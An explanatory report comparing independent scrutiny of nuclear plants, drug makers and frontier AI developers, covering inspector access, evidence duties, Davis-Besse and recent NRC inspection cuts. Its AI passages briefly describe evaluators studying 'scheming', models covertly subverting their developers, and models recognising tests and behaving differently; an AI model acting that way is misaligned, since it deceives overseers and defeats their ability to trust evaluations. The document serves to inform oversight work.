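# Independent scrutiny of technology developers: access, information and influence in nuclear power, medicines, biotechnology and AI

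## Who the scrutiny bodies are and what they examine

Independent scrutiny of technology developers means that people who do not answer to a company's or laboratory's management examine its products, sites and conduct. Nuclear power plants, drug makers and biological laboratories have been subject to it for decades, and some of the bodies that examine them can enter the premises, demand records and order work to stop. Scrutiny of the companies that train general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. The oldest risk assessment listed in *Featured Research*, the catalogue of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates from March 2023. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let METR and a few other evaluators work inside the company, on terms that each company negotiated (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026; OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

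A *developer* is the organisation that makes or operates the technology, which may be a reactor operator, a drug's sponsor, a laboratory or an AI company. *Frontier AI developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A *scrutiny body* is an organisation outside the developer's management that examines its products, sites or conduct and reports what it finds. It can be part of the same institution as the developer. Universities, for example, have their own committees that can refuse a colleague's experiment.

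### Why outsiders look at all

One reason for outside scrutiny is that the organisation that built a reactor or tested a new drug knows the most about it and gains from a favourable verdict, yet everyone else depends on what it chooses to disclose. Tobacco companies concealed their data on the harm their products did for about fifty years. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites this precedent in arguing that AI developers will face similar incentives. Some of the harm can also fall on people who never bought the product, such as a family living downwind of a reactor, and who therefore can't respond as a dissatisfied customer would by going elsewhere. Even an honest developer will miss faults, because it has little incentive to look for them in its own product and no single firm has all the expertise needed to find them.

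That 2023 paper, written for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, also gave the AI field the term "external scrutiny". Anderljung and colleagues used it to mean that people who are not the developer's employees take part in producing and distributing risk assessments. The term covered auditing, model testing, academic research and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). When the paper appeared, the British government had just put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, and fifteen companies had signed voluntary White House commitments that called for outside red-teaming, but few people had worked out what good scrutiny would consist of.

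Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to establish what a model can do, whether it reliably acts as its developer and users intend, and what effects it has on the world. They said this requires access, a "searching attitude", proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means that scrutinisers try to break the model and look for abilities nobody has thought to test, more like scientists than auditors working through a checklist. They also asked for at least six months of outside testing before a company released a frontier model of that generation.

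### Access, information, influence and independence

Discussions of oversight often conflate access, information and influence, which can exist separately. *Access* is the ability to reach places, systems, people and records and examine them directly. *Information* is the evidence a scrutiny body obtains, whether it collects the evidence itself or the developer has to provide it. *Influence* is the power of a finding to change what the developer does, through law, money, reputation or persuasion.

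Inspectors can have access to a product and still be misled about it. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, so regulators who measured the cars directly got a false picture of their emissions on the road. Outside bodies can also get information without the developer's involvement. METR's catalogue marks its 2025 assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement, which was possible because both developers publish their models for anyone to download.

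A scrutiny body may be unable to publish much of what it learns. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI in November 2026 and will talk to OpenAI's staff as part of the work. Under the terms Apollo announced, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to the point or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

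Publishing a finding does not necessarily change what a developer does. A company can keep selling a model after an evaluator reports an alarming result about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' work inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier conceded the same about external scrutiny in general, and thought that regulators and the public might need more ways to influence developers before it could have much effect.

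*Independence* is freedom from the developer's influence, and from political pressure, in choosing questions, reaching conclusions and reporting them. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud, had external auditors with access to its accounts. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the auditors' failure partly to their lack of independence from Enron's management, along with formulaic standards and weak oversight of the auditors. For AI, they name four decisions over which a developer must give up some control: who does the scrutiny and for what pay, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. They single out access. Whoever grants it can block the scrutiny by withholding it, whatever the contract says about free publication.

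Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding definition in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Under it, evaluators must be able to exercise their own judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. They must also have the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and the means to keep doing so over time. The paper opens with a 2025 joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision) by several governments' AI institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The case shows that an institute can be a credited co-author of an evaluation without controlling how it runs, though Adan and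 colleagues note that the record does not prove Kenya could not have repeated the test alone.

### Five kinds of scrutiny body

Scrutiny bodies fall into five kinds, according to who runs them. The most familiar is the *state regulator with its own inspectors*. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and employs *resident inspectors*, who are stationed permanently at the plants they inspect. Each plant has at least two, and in December 2022 the NRC put the total at about 150, including some at fuel factories and at reactors under construction. The utility remains responsible for safety. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the utility must meet the regulations and the NRC confirms that it does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does comparable work for medicines. A company may not market a new drug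 in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the trial evidence and approved the drug, and FDA inspectors visit the factories.

An *international inspectorate* acts for many governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency, in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It deals with governments, whereas the NRC deals with companies. Inspectors from both may work in the same building, but the agency's safeguards inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, while the NRC's resident inspectors check that equipment such as pumps works.

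*Industry peer reviewers* and *committees inside the institution* have closer ties to the people they examine. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It reviews each plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities. At a university or company, an institutional biosafety committee reviews planned experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined in the laboratory). Some of its members must come from outside the institution.

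AI developers have relied heavily on *private evaluators*, which differ in funding and focus. Donations fund METR, which states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though much of its testing depends on the large amounts of free computing they provide on their models. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research, one of the best-known private evaluators, focuses on *scheming*, its word for models covertly subverting their developers to pursue unintended goals. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and setting up a separate team to build commercial products for monitoring AI agents.

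The government AI institutes are hard to classify because they are publicly funded and answer to ministers, but have gained access to models much as private evaluators do, largely by agreement with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, both have technical staff who test models. In its answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI named both institutes, along with the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside parties it had worked with. OpenAI added that its outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release.

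In *New rules?*, a study of British drug, finance and climate regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) concluded that the UK government's AI institute needed a statutory basis, alongside regulators with real enforcement powers. They found that voluntary and industry-led schemes were no substitute. The boundary between state and private bodies is also blurred on the private side, because METR receives some of its funding from the UK government's institute and does paid technical work for the European AI Office.

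### What there is to examine

A reactor is at a known site and has extensive records. The NRC's inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch staff run the plant, and observe tests and repairs of important equipment. They also check the plant's records of problems and their remedies, and hear safety concerns from employees. Much of this work is comparing what the inspectors see with written requirements.

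Examining a drug itself reveals little about whether it works, so the evidence comes from trials on patients, the records doctors kept during those trials, and the factory, where every batch has to match the substance the patients took. Some harms appear only once large numbers of people use the medicine, so drug regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

In a biological laboratory, reviewers examine the organisms, the equipment and procedures that contain them, and the training of the people who handle them. Plans for experiments are as important to review as the laboratory itself, because the dangerous step may be an experiment that nobody has performed yet, and a review after the result would be too late.

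An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. During training the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called *checkpoints*, which allow an evaluator to see when a behaviour appeared. The model's *safeguards* are training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and systems that monitor its activity. *Internal use* is the developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations.

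How much of this an evaluator sees depends on the kind of access. With *black-box access*, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights and the computations inside the model. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted scrutinisers to have, among other things, a version of the model without its safety training, older versions for comparison, the ability to train the model further and observe the results, and enough knowledge of the training data to anticipate problems. In 2023 they judged that methods based on a model's internals were still at an early stage.

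For some years most outside testers examined the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most serious risks, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, and because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo was seeking embedded work when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but others had made the argument earlier and were acting on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

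AI evaluators have weaker evidence than nuclear inspectors. They mostly give a model questions or staged situations and analyse what it does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure the results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that accuracy falls further when evaluators test a system rather than a single model, and further still when they test many agents acting together. A nuclear inspector can check a valve against a standard that engineers agreed on years ago, but no such standard exists for most of what worries people about AI models, so the evaluator has to devise the test and defend it in the same report.

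*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and split each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the state supervises them. Public bodies tended to do more where information was sensitive, checking was costly, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. The study did not measure which regimes worked better, so this pattern shows what governments have chosen and is only indirect evidence of what works. Based on it, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct part in white-box testing of advanced AI and leave most black-box testing to private evaluators under public oversight. In OpenAI's 2026 pilot, however, the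 job of analysing the models' internals went to a private company, Goodfire.

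## The right to enter: nuclear and drug inspectors on site

American law gives the NRC's resident inspectors much the same freedom of movement as the people who work at the plant. The rule, section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.70), applies to every company that holds a reactor licence or has applied for one. In FindLaw's text, current to January 2025, the company must open its records, premises, activities and nuclear material to inspection. Once it has a licence or a construction permit, it must also provide a rent-free office on the site, with heating, lighting and cleaning, where nobody can see or overhear the inspector at work. The suggested size for a single reactor is 250 square feet, enough for one full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visitors from the NRC. The NRC supplies its own furniture and telephones.

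NRC inspectors must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Utilities and inspectors have sometimes disagreed about what this means in practice. In 1979 an inspector questioned the access procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, and its owner wrote to the NRC about the wording. NRC guidance that cites the letter treats some areas separately, but elsewhere requires the company to let inspectors in immediately and without an escort.

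At power reactors, the company must also make sure that its employees and contractors don't tell anyone else that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Without that rule, a guard could phone ahead, and a crew that had been skipping a step would have time to start following the procedure before the inspector reached them.

### A resident's week and the visiting teams

Stationing inspectors at nuclear plants began as a trial by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and had twenty inspectors at plants in 1978. It expanded the programme quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

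An illustrated guide on the website of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority sets out the daily routine of the NRC's resident inspectors. They start in the control room, where the operators tell them what state the plant is in. They then attend the managers' "plan of the day" meeting to learn what work to expect, and report to the NRC's regional office. They plan the rest of the day themselves, with safety as the main criterion. IPM Newsroom's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant* describes how the two residents at the Illinois plant try to get to every room over a couple of weeks and drop in on the night shift. Residents also make the NRC's first assessment when something goes wrong. They may spend at most seven years at one plant.

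Specialists from the regional offices do the work that needs more people or narrower expertise, such as checking engineering calculations or radiation protection. The NRC normally announces these team visits so that the plant can have the right staff and documents ready, but it doesn't announce the residents' daily inspections. The largest visit in recent years was an engineering inspection that took about 490 hours of direct work. The other three engineering visits in the four-year cycle took 210 hours each.

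The NRC staff report *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviews ten years of results from the procedure for checking whether a company identifies and fixes its own problems. Inspectors using this procedure made 972 findings, more than under any other. Only twelve rose above the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance, and none of those came from the team that visited every two years to review the whole problem-fixing system. The staff concluded that daily inspection and the yearly follow-up of selected problems were more likely than the team's visits to find significant faults.

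This is some of the best evidence that continuous presence helps, but it rests on only twelve findings and covers only one kind of team. Engineering teams look for design errors that a person walking round the plant would probably never see, and the same staff paper acknowledges that some hidden problems may go unnoticed without large teams.

Keeping inspectors on site also depends on filling their posts. In 2025, staffing fell below 90 per cent at seven resident offices, which the NRC described as an improvement on earlier years.

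British nuclear inspectors have rights of entry comparable to those of American resident inspectors, and more authority to act on their own. Under the Energy Act 2013, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation may enter a site at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous, and can require people to answer questions. They can also serve a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury. An American resident inspector who finds something serious tells the plant's operators and NRC managers, and the agency then decides whether to take enforcement action.

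### Inside a drug factory

The FDA has no resident inspectors, so its investigators visit factories. Their authority comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374). They show their credentials and give the person in charge a written notice of inspection. The law doesn't require them to send the notice ahead, and one notice covers the whole inspection, however many times they come and go. They must enter at reasonable times and inspect within reasonable limits.

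Investigators can examine the building, equipment, materials, containers and labels at any establishment the Act covers. In drug factories, they can also inspect all records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether a medicine is adulterated or misbranded, or on other violations of the Act. A medicine legally counts as adulterated if it was made under poor manufacturing conditions, even if no test has found a fault in it.

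Investigators acting under this power can't demand financial data, prices, sales figures or most personnel files. They can see shipping records and the qualifications of technical staff, so they can check whether the chemist who released a batch had the right training. Research data are also exempt, except for data on new drugs and certain other products that companies already have to report or keep open to inspection. Without this exception, investigators couldn't demand much of the evidence for a new medicine.

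That evidence is often held outside the factory. A provision that Congress added in December 2022 states explicitly that the FDA may enter the sites where companies and their contractors run trials, analyse the results or keep the records. It also covers the ethics boards that review trials. Investigators can copy the records and must get access to the computer systems that hold them. Congress specified that the new text should not be read to imply that the FDA had lacked this authority before.

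Before leaving a factory, the investigators must give the person in charge a written report of any conditions they think show that products are contaminated or made in insanitary surroundings. They also leave a receipt for any samples they have taken. The FDA lists the investigators' observations on Form 483 and decides later whether the firm has broken the law. The firm therefore learns of the problems at once and can start to fix or contest them.

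The FDA may also ask a drug maker to send any records it could have inspected in person, either before a visit or in place of one. It must describe the records and explain why it wants them, and the firm must supply them at its own expense. The FDA still has the right to visit. It relied on remote assessments when the pandemic stopped travel, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA used them less once inspections resumed and planned to keep them mostly for targeted purposes.

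Refusing entry is itself an offence. Since 2012 the law has also treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. The drug is then illegal to sell in the United States, whatever its quality.

### Surprise visits to foreign factories

For many years FDA investigators could arrive at an American drug factory without warning, while a factory in India or China that made the same medicine was told in advance. GAO's *Drug Safety*, testimony on the FDA's oversight of foreign drug makers, reports that foreign factories got up to twelve weeks' notice. That is enough time to repair equipment and tidy the records. The FDA also relied on translators provided by the factories, and its investigators doubted the accuracy of the translations.

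Neither the Act nor the FDA's own regulations require the agency to warn foreign manufacturers of inspections, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out. Inspections abroad are harder than domestic ones, since an American official needs permission to enter the country and can't force open a factory there. The FDA's practical power comes from its ability to keep products out of the American market.

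The FDA piloted unannounced inspections in India and China, and on 6 May 2025 it said it would extend them to other foreign factories. It also promised investigators clearer rules on refusing lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. The agency was then making about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year across all its products. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign firms had time to prepare.

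Those figures show that foreign inspections are worth making, but not how much giving no warning adds, because foreign and domestic factories also differ in other ways. The pilot should have answered that question. According to Pharma Manufacturing, the FDA was still evaluating interim results as of January 2025, so it announced the extension about four months later without having published a clear measure of the benefit.

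A shortage of investigators limits what the policy can achieve. The FDA's general pool of drug investigators had 37 vacancies in June 2024, or 16 per cent, up from 20 in November 2021, according to GAO figures in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*. The smaller group that works only on foreign drug factories had filled 18 of its 21 posts, partly because the pilot had brought money for more positions. FDA officials told GAO that departures had left many inexperienced investigators and reduced how many inspections the agency could complete. The causes they gave included pay and the frequency and conditions of travel, and more foreign visits will add to the travel.

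### When an inspector needs a warrant

In the United States, a statute that grants a right of entry may not be enough to let an inspector in without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect the working area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, although the safety law plainly authorised the inspection.

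The Court made such warrants easy to get. An inspector only has to show a judge that the firm was chosen under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as one that picks workplaces by type of industry. The inspector doesn't need evidence that the firm has broken the law. The warrant's main purposes are to stop officials from singling out whomever they like and to let the owner know what the search may cover.

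The justices left an exception for industries with a long history of close government supervision, reasoning that anyone who enters such a business knows to expect it. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that dismantle cars, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for applying the exception. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and by limiting when, where and how far officials may search.

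In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to hotels and counted only four industries that it had ever placed in the category: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. Lower courts have treated drug manufacture as closely regulated, and section 704's details about credentials, times and exempt records help it meet the third condition in *Burger*. Reactor operators are in a different position because they need a licence to run a plant, and the licence requires them to permit inspection. The NRC traces its authority to section 161o of the Atomic Energy Act.

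The FDA rarely needs a warrant to inspect a firm. In the 1988 fiscal year it carried out more than 20,000 inspections and asked the Department of Justice to seek warrants in only twelve cases. These figures are old, but they suggest that most firms let investigators in because they accept the FDA's role or see little to gain from resisting.

### Davis-Besse: inspectors on site and a hole in the reactor

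Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Resident inspectors worked there throughout the late 1990s, while acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the reactor's steel lid so the control rods can move in and out. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps through and leaves the acid behind, and concentrated boric acid corrodes the lid's steel.

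Signs of this had appeared for years. From 1999, workers had to change the filters on the radiation monitors inside the containment building every day or two because rust and boric acid kept clogging them. They also repeatedly cleaned acid deposits off the building's air coolers. When the plant shut down for refuelling in April 2000, staff photographed rust-red deposits that had run down from the top of the lid. They removed some of the material and restarted the reactor with the rest still there. An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the agency's inspectors had known about several of these signs but had not followed them up.

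In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the plant's nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the reactor lid and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked operators for information about their nozzles and wanted the plants most at risk to inspect them by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, proposed to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

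NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December but never issued it. After weeks of meetings, the agency and FirstEnergy agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, and the company agreed to take precautions until then, including running the reactor at a slightly lower temperature. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that the acid had eaten a cavity more than six inches deep into the steel lid beside it. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water at that spot, and it had not been designed to do so.

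The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the delay in December 2002. He concluded that the NRC had made its decision in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that NRC staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting, when the law required them to be reasonably sure the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's judgement.

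The earlier failure was more serious than the delay, which added less than seven weeks to a danger that had been growing for years. Access alone could not have prevented that failure. The reactor's lid sits under insulation in a highly radioactive area, so people can examine it closely only when the reactor is shut down. Even then, workers had to look through small openings at its base because FirstEnergy had put off cutting larger ones. Inspectors who saw the clogged filters and the rust lacked the training to recognise what the two signs meant together.

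NRC staff also relied on what the company told them. In its replies to the NRC in 2001, FirstEnergy misrepresented how thoroughly it had cleaned and examined the reactor lid in earlier shutdowns, and in 2006 it admitted to the Department of Justice that employees had done so knowingly. A resident inspector with free access to the plant could in principle have compared those replies with the photographs from April 2000, but nobody at the NRC did so in time.

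### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The United States is reducing the time its nuclear inspectors spend on inspection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and President Trump's executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks under each procedure, instead of aiming for an average number as before. In February 2026 its staff proposed much larger cuts, and the commissioners approved most of them on 25 March.

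The NRC staff's figures are for a site with two reactors, in hours of direct inspection a year:

| Area | Before the changes | Staff proposal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-fixing, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The inspection programme's total falls by 38 per cent, after shrinking by only about 7 per cent over the previous 25 years. Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and the NRC will do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

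The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace the large inspections with a 175-hour visit every year. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo that records the decision, schedules the visit every three years instead, which averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280. The commissioners kept the team that reviews how companies fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but it will be smaller and visit every three years. Resident inspectors will take over some of the specialists' work, and the commissioners ordered extra training for them.

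Security inspection is changing in a similar way. The NRC has run mock attacks on plants to test their guards, but by 2028 the companies will run these drills themselves while the NRC watches, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026). The article gives the new total for routine security inspection as 149 to 170 hours a year.

The staff's main argument is that plants have become safer. The number of events that could have led to serious damage fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been roughly half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. These improvements happened under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so they can't show how plants will perform with 1,245. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate how many hours effective oversight needs,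 and they listed later detection of declining safety among their plan's risks.

Some of the changes bear directly on what went wrong at Davis-Besse. The staff recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing a survey and the industry's good record. They also raised the threshold for writing up a finding. Inspectors will now generally record a fault that could disrupt a reactor's operation only if it has had an actual effect, while a fault that might cause trouble later counts as minor. The company must still correct a minor fault, but it will no longer appear as a finding in a public report. The proposal's sign-off sheet records an objection from the head of Region III, the NRC office responsible for Ohio. The paper mentions a formal dissent about the new threshold, but the agency has not published the dissent.

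Critics have focused on the combined effect of the changes. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency*, said the cuts would allow more self-policing by the industry. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found in September 2026 that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. That same month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which senators supported a more efficient NRC but questioned whether it had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms.

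The NRC plans to finish its own review of the new programme in December 2028. The commissioners have said they could adjust inspections again if they see a significant decline in safety performance. That signal would have come too late at Davis-Besse, because the NRC considered the plant well run until workers found the hole.

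## The duty to produce evidence and hand it over

An inspector can only find evidence that already exists, such as a logbook, a clogged filter or a tablet on a production line. Evidence that a new heart drug prevents heart attacks doesn't exist until somebody gives the drug to thousands of patients, gives thousands of others a dummy pill or an older treatment, and counts the heart attacks in both groups. American law requires the company that wants to sell the drug to run this trial and give the FDA the results.

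The FDA gets most of what it knows about a medicine from evidence the company must produce and hand over, and uses inspections largely to check that the company's account is true. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* magazine investigation of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's office of generic drugs for ten years, as saying in 2009, "We depend on that information to be truthful."

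### Permission to begin human trials

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA an *investigational new drug application*. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the company to describe how it makes the drug, what animal tests have found and what trials it plans. For each animal study that supports the drug's safety, the company must supply a full table of the data. It must also tell the FDA where it keeps the records, so that inspectors can examine them.

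The company may start its trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency stops it. The FDA acknowledges in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3* that this gives reviewers little time. The company can't sell the drug, however, until the FDA approves it.

Every trial has a *protocol*, a written plan that the company files beforehand. Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and mainly test side effects and doses, so an outline may be enough. Phase 2 trials have up to several hundred patients and phase 3 trials up to several thousand. Their protocols must explain in detail who can take part, what kind of control group there will be, what the doctors will measure and how the trial will limit bias. The FDA and the company also agree on the *end points*, the outcomes that will count as success, according to *Premarket assessment*, an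 overview of drug review by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

If companies could choose the end point after seeing the results, they could often find one that made the drug look good. They must therefore file any significant change to a phase 2 or 3 protocol, such as dropping a control group or a safety test, before making it, unless the change removes an immediate danger to patients. There is no second 30-day wait, so a revised trial can continue once the FDA has received the change and an ethics board has approved it, even if no FDA reviewer has read it yet.

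### Reports of harm during a trial

While a trial is running, the company must review safety information about the drug from any source and any country. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets the deadlines for reporting serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. If such a reaction kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death, the company must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of first learning of it. For other such reactions, including those that put a patient in hospital, the limit is 15 calendar days. The 15 days begin only when the company decides that the case qualifies, so a slow decision delays the deadline, although the rule requires the company to investigate promptly.

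The company has to report a reaction only if there is some evidence that the drug caused it. One case is enough for a rare injury that doctors strongly associate with drugs. But some elderly patients would have heart attacks without the drug, so the company has to compare the group taking it with the control group and report the heart attacks if they are more frequent with the drug. An outside committee that can see the results while the trial continues often makes this comparison.

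A report doesn't count as an admission that the drug was to blame, and the company can still deny it, so it has one less reason to withhold the report. Once a year, the company must also list every participant who died and everyone who dropped out in association with an adverse event, whether or not anyone thought the drug was responsible.

### The marketing application

To sell the drug, the company files a *new drug application* (NDA). eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires reports of every study of the drug that the company sponsored, including controlled trials that it abandoned. Without this rule, a company could run six trials and submit only the two that succeeded. The application must also include relevant information that the company received from anyone else, such as unpublished papers.

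The application contains data on each patient in the main trials, except for any tables the FDA has agreed beforehand are irrelevant. The company must normally add the *case report form*, the individual record that the trial's doctors filled in, for everyone who died during a study or left because of an adverse event, including patients who took the placebo.

Reviewers need these forms because a summary table may not show the judgements behind it. If the company's staff classify a possible heart attack as chest pain, the table will show one fewer heart attack, and a reviewer would need the patient's record to question that classification. Reviewers can ask for more forms, and the review may take longer if the company doesn't supply them within 30 days. The FDA can also ask for enough samples of the drug to run each quality test three times in its own laboratories.

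### Reanalysis and visits to trial sites

With data on individual patients, FDA statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try different assumptions. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA sometimes challenges the company's conclusions based on its own analysis.

GlaxoSmithKline sponsored a large trial, called RECORD, of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. The trial's investigators reported that the drug did not raise the overall risk of cardiovascular illness or death. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the FDA, went through case report forms from the trial and concluded that its handling of heart problems had favoured the drug. The FDA made the company commission an independent re-examination by researchers at Duke University. Their results, in 2013, broadly agreed with the original ones, and the FDA then relaxed its restrictions on the drug. Access to the forms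 let Marciniak challenge the reported findings and let other experts test his challenge.

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, has traditionally worked from companies' study reports and statistical analyses. Its assessors could ask for more when they had doubts, but they did not routinely receive the patient-level data they would need to redo the analyses. In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies could submit such data voluntarily. As of early 2025 it had not made the data a standard part of every application, so its assessors still had to trust companies' calculations more than the FDA's assessors did.

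Reanalysis may not expose invented patients, so inspectors visit hospitals, clinics and laboratories to compare the data in the application with the original medical records. They can visit only some of the sites, and they use the company's documents to help choose which ones. The protocols name the doctors and research sites, and the marketing application lists the studies in which the company has already checked patients' original records.

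One such inspection started the Ranbaxy affair. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta Laboratories, an Indian company that Ranbaxy had hired to test its HIV medicines. Eban reports that the inspectors found identical results for different patients, as if someone had photocopied them. Vimta told Eban that it had done the studies as required and had not intended them for use outside India.

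### After approval

Trials can miss rare reactions, so after approval the manufacturer must still report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. The FDA can require further studies if it learns of new risks. The manufacturer must also send the FDA a *field alert* within three working days of learning that a batch already on sale may be faulty, for example because the medicine is breaking down too fast.

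The manufacturer no longer controls who takes the drug or who records what happened. It learns of many reactions only if a doctor or patient contacts it, and nobody knows how many go unreported. The FDA also gets reports directly from doctors and patients, so it can partly check what the manufacturer passes on.

### The same duty at a nuclear plant

A company that wants to run a reactor must also submit a *safety analysis report*. In it, the company describes the plant and the site and calculates whether the safety equipment would cope with possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. More of the evidence comes from calculation than in a drug application, because nobody can break a working reactor's main cooling pipe as a test. Tests on components and smaller models support the calculations. The operator must keep the report up to date, and NRC inspectors check the plant against it.

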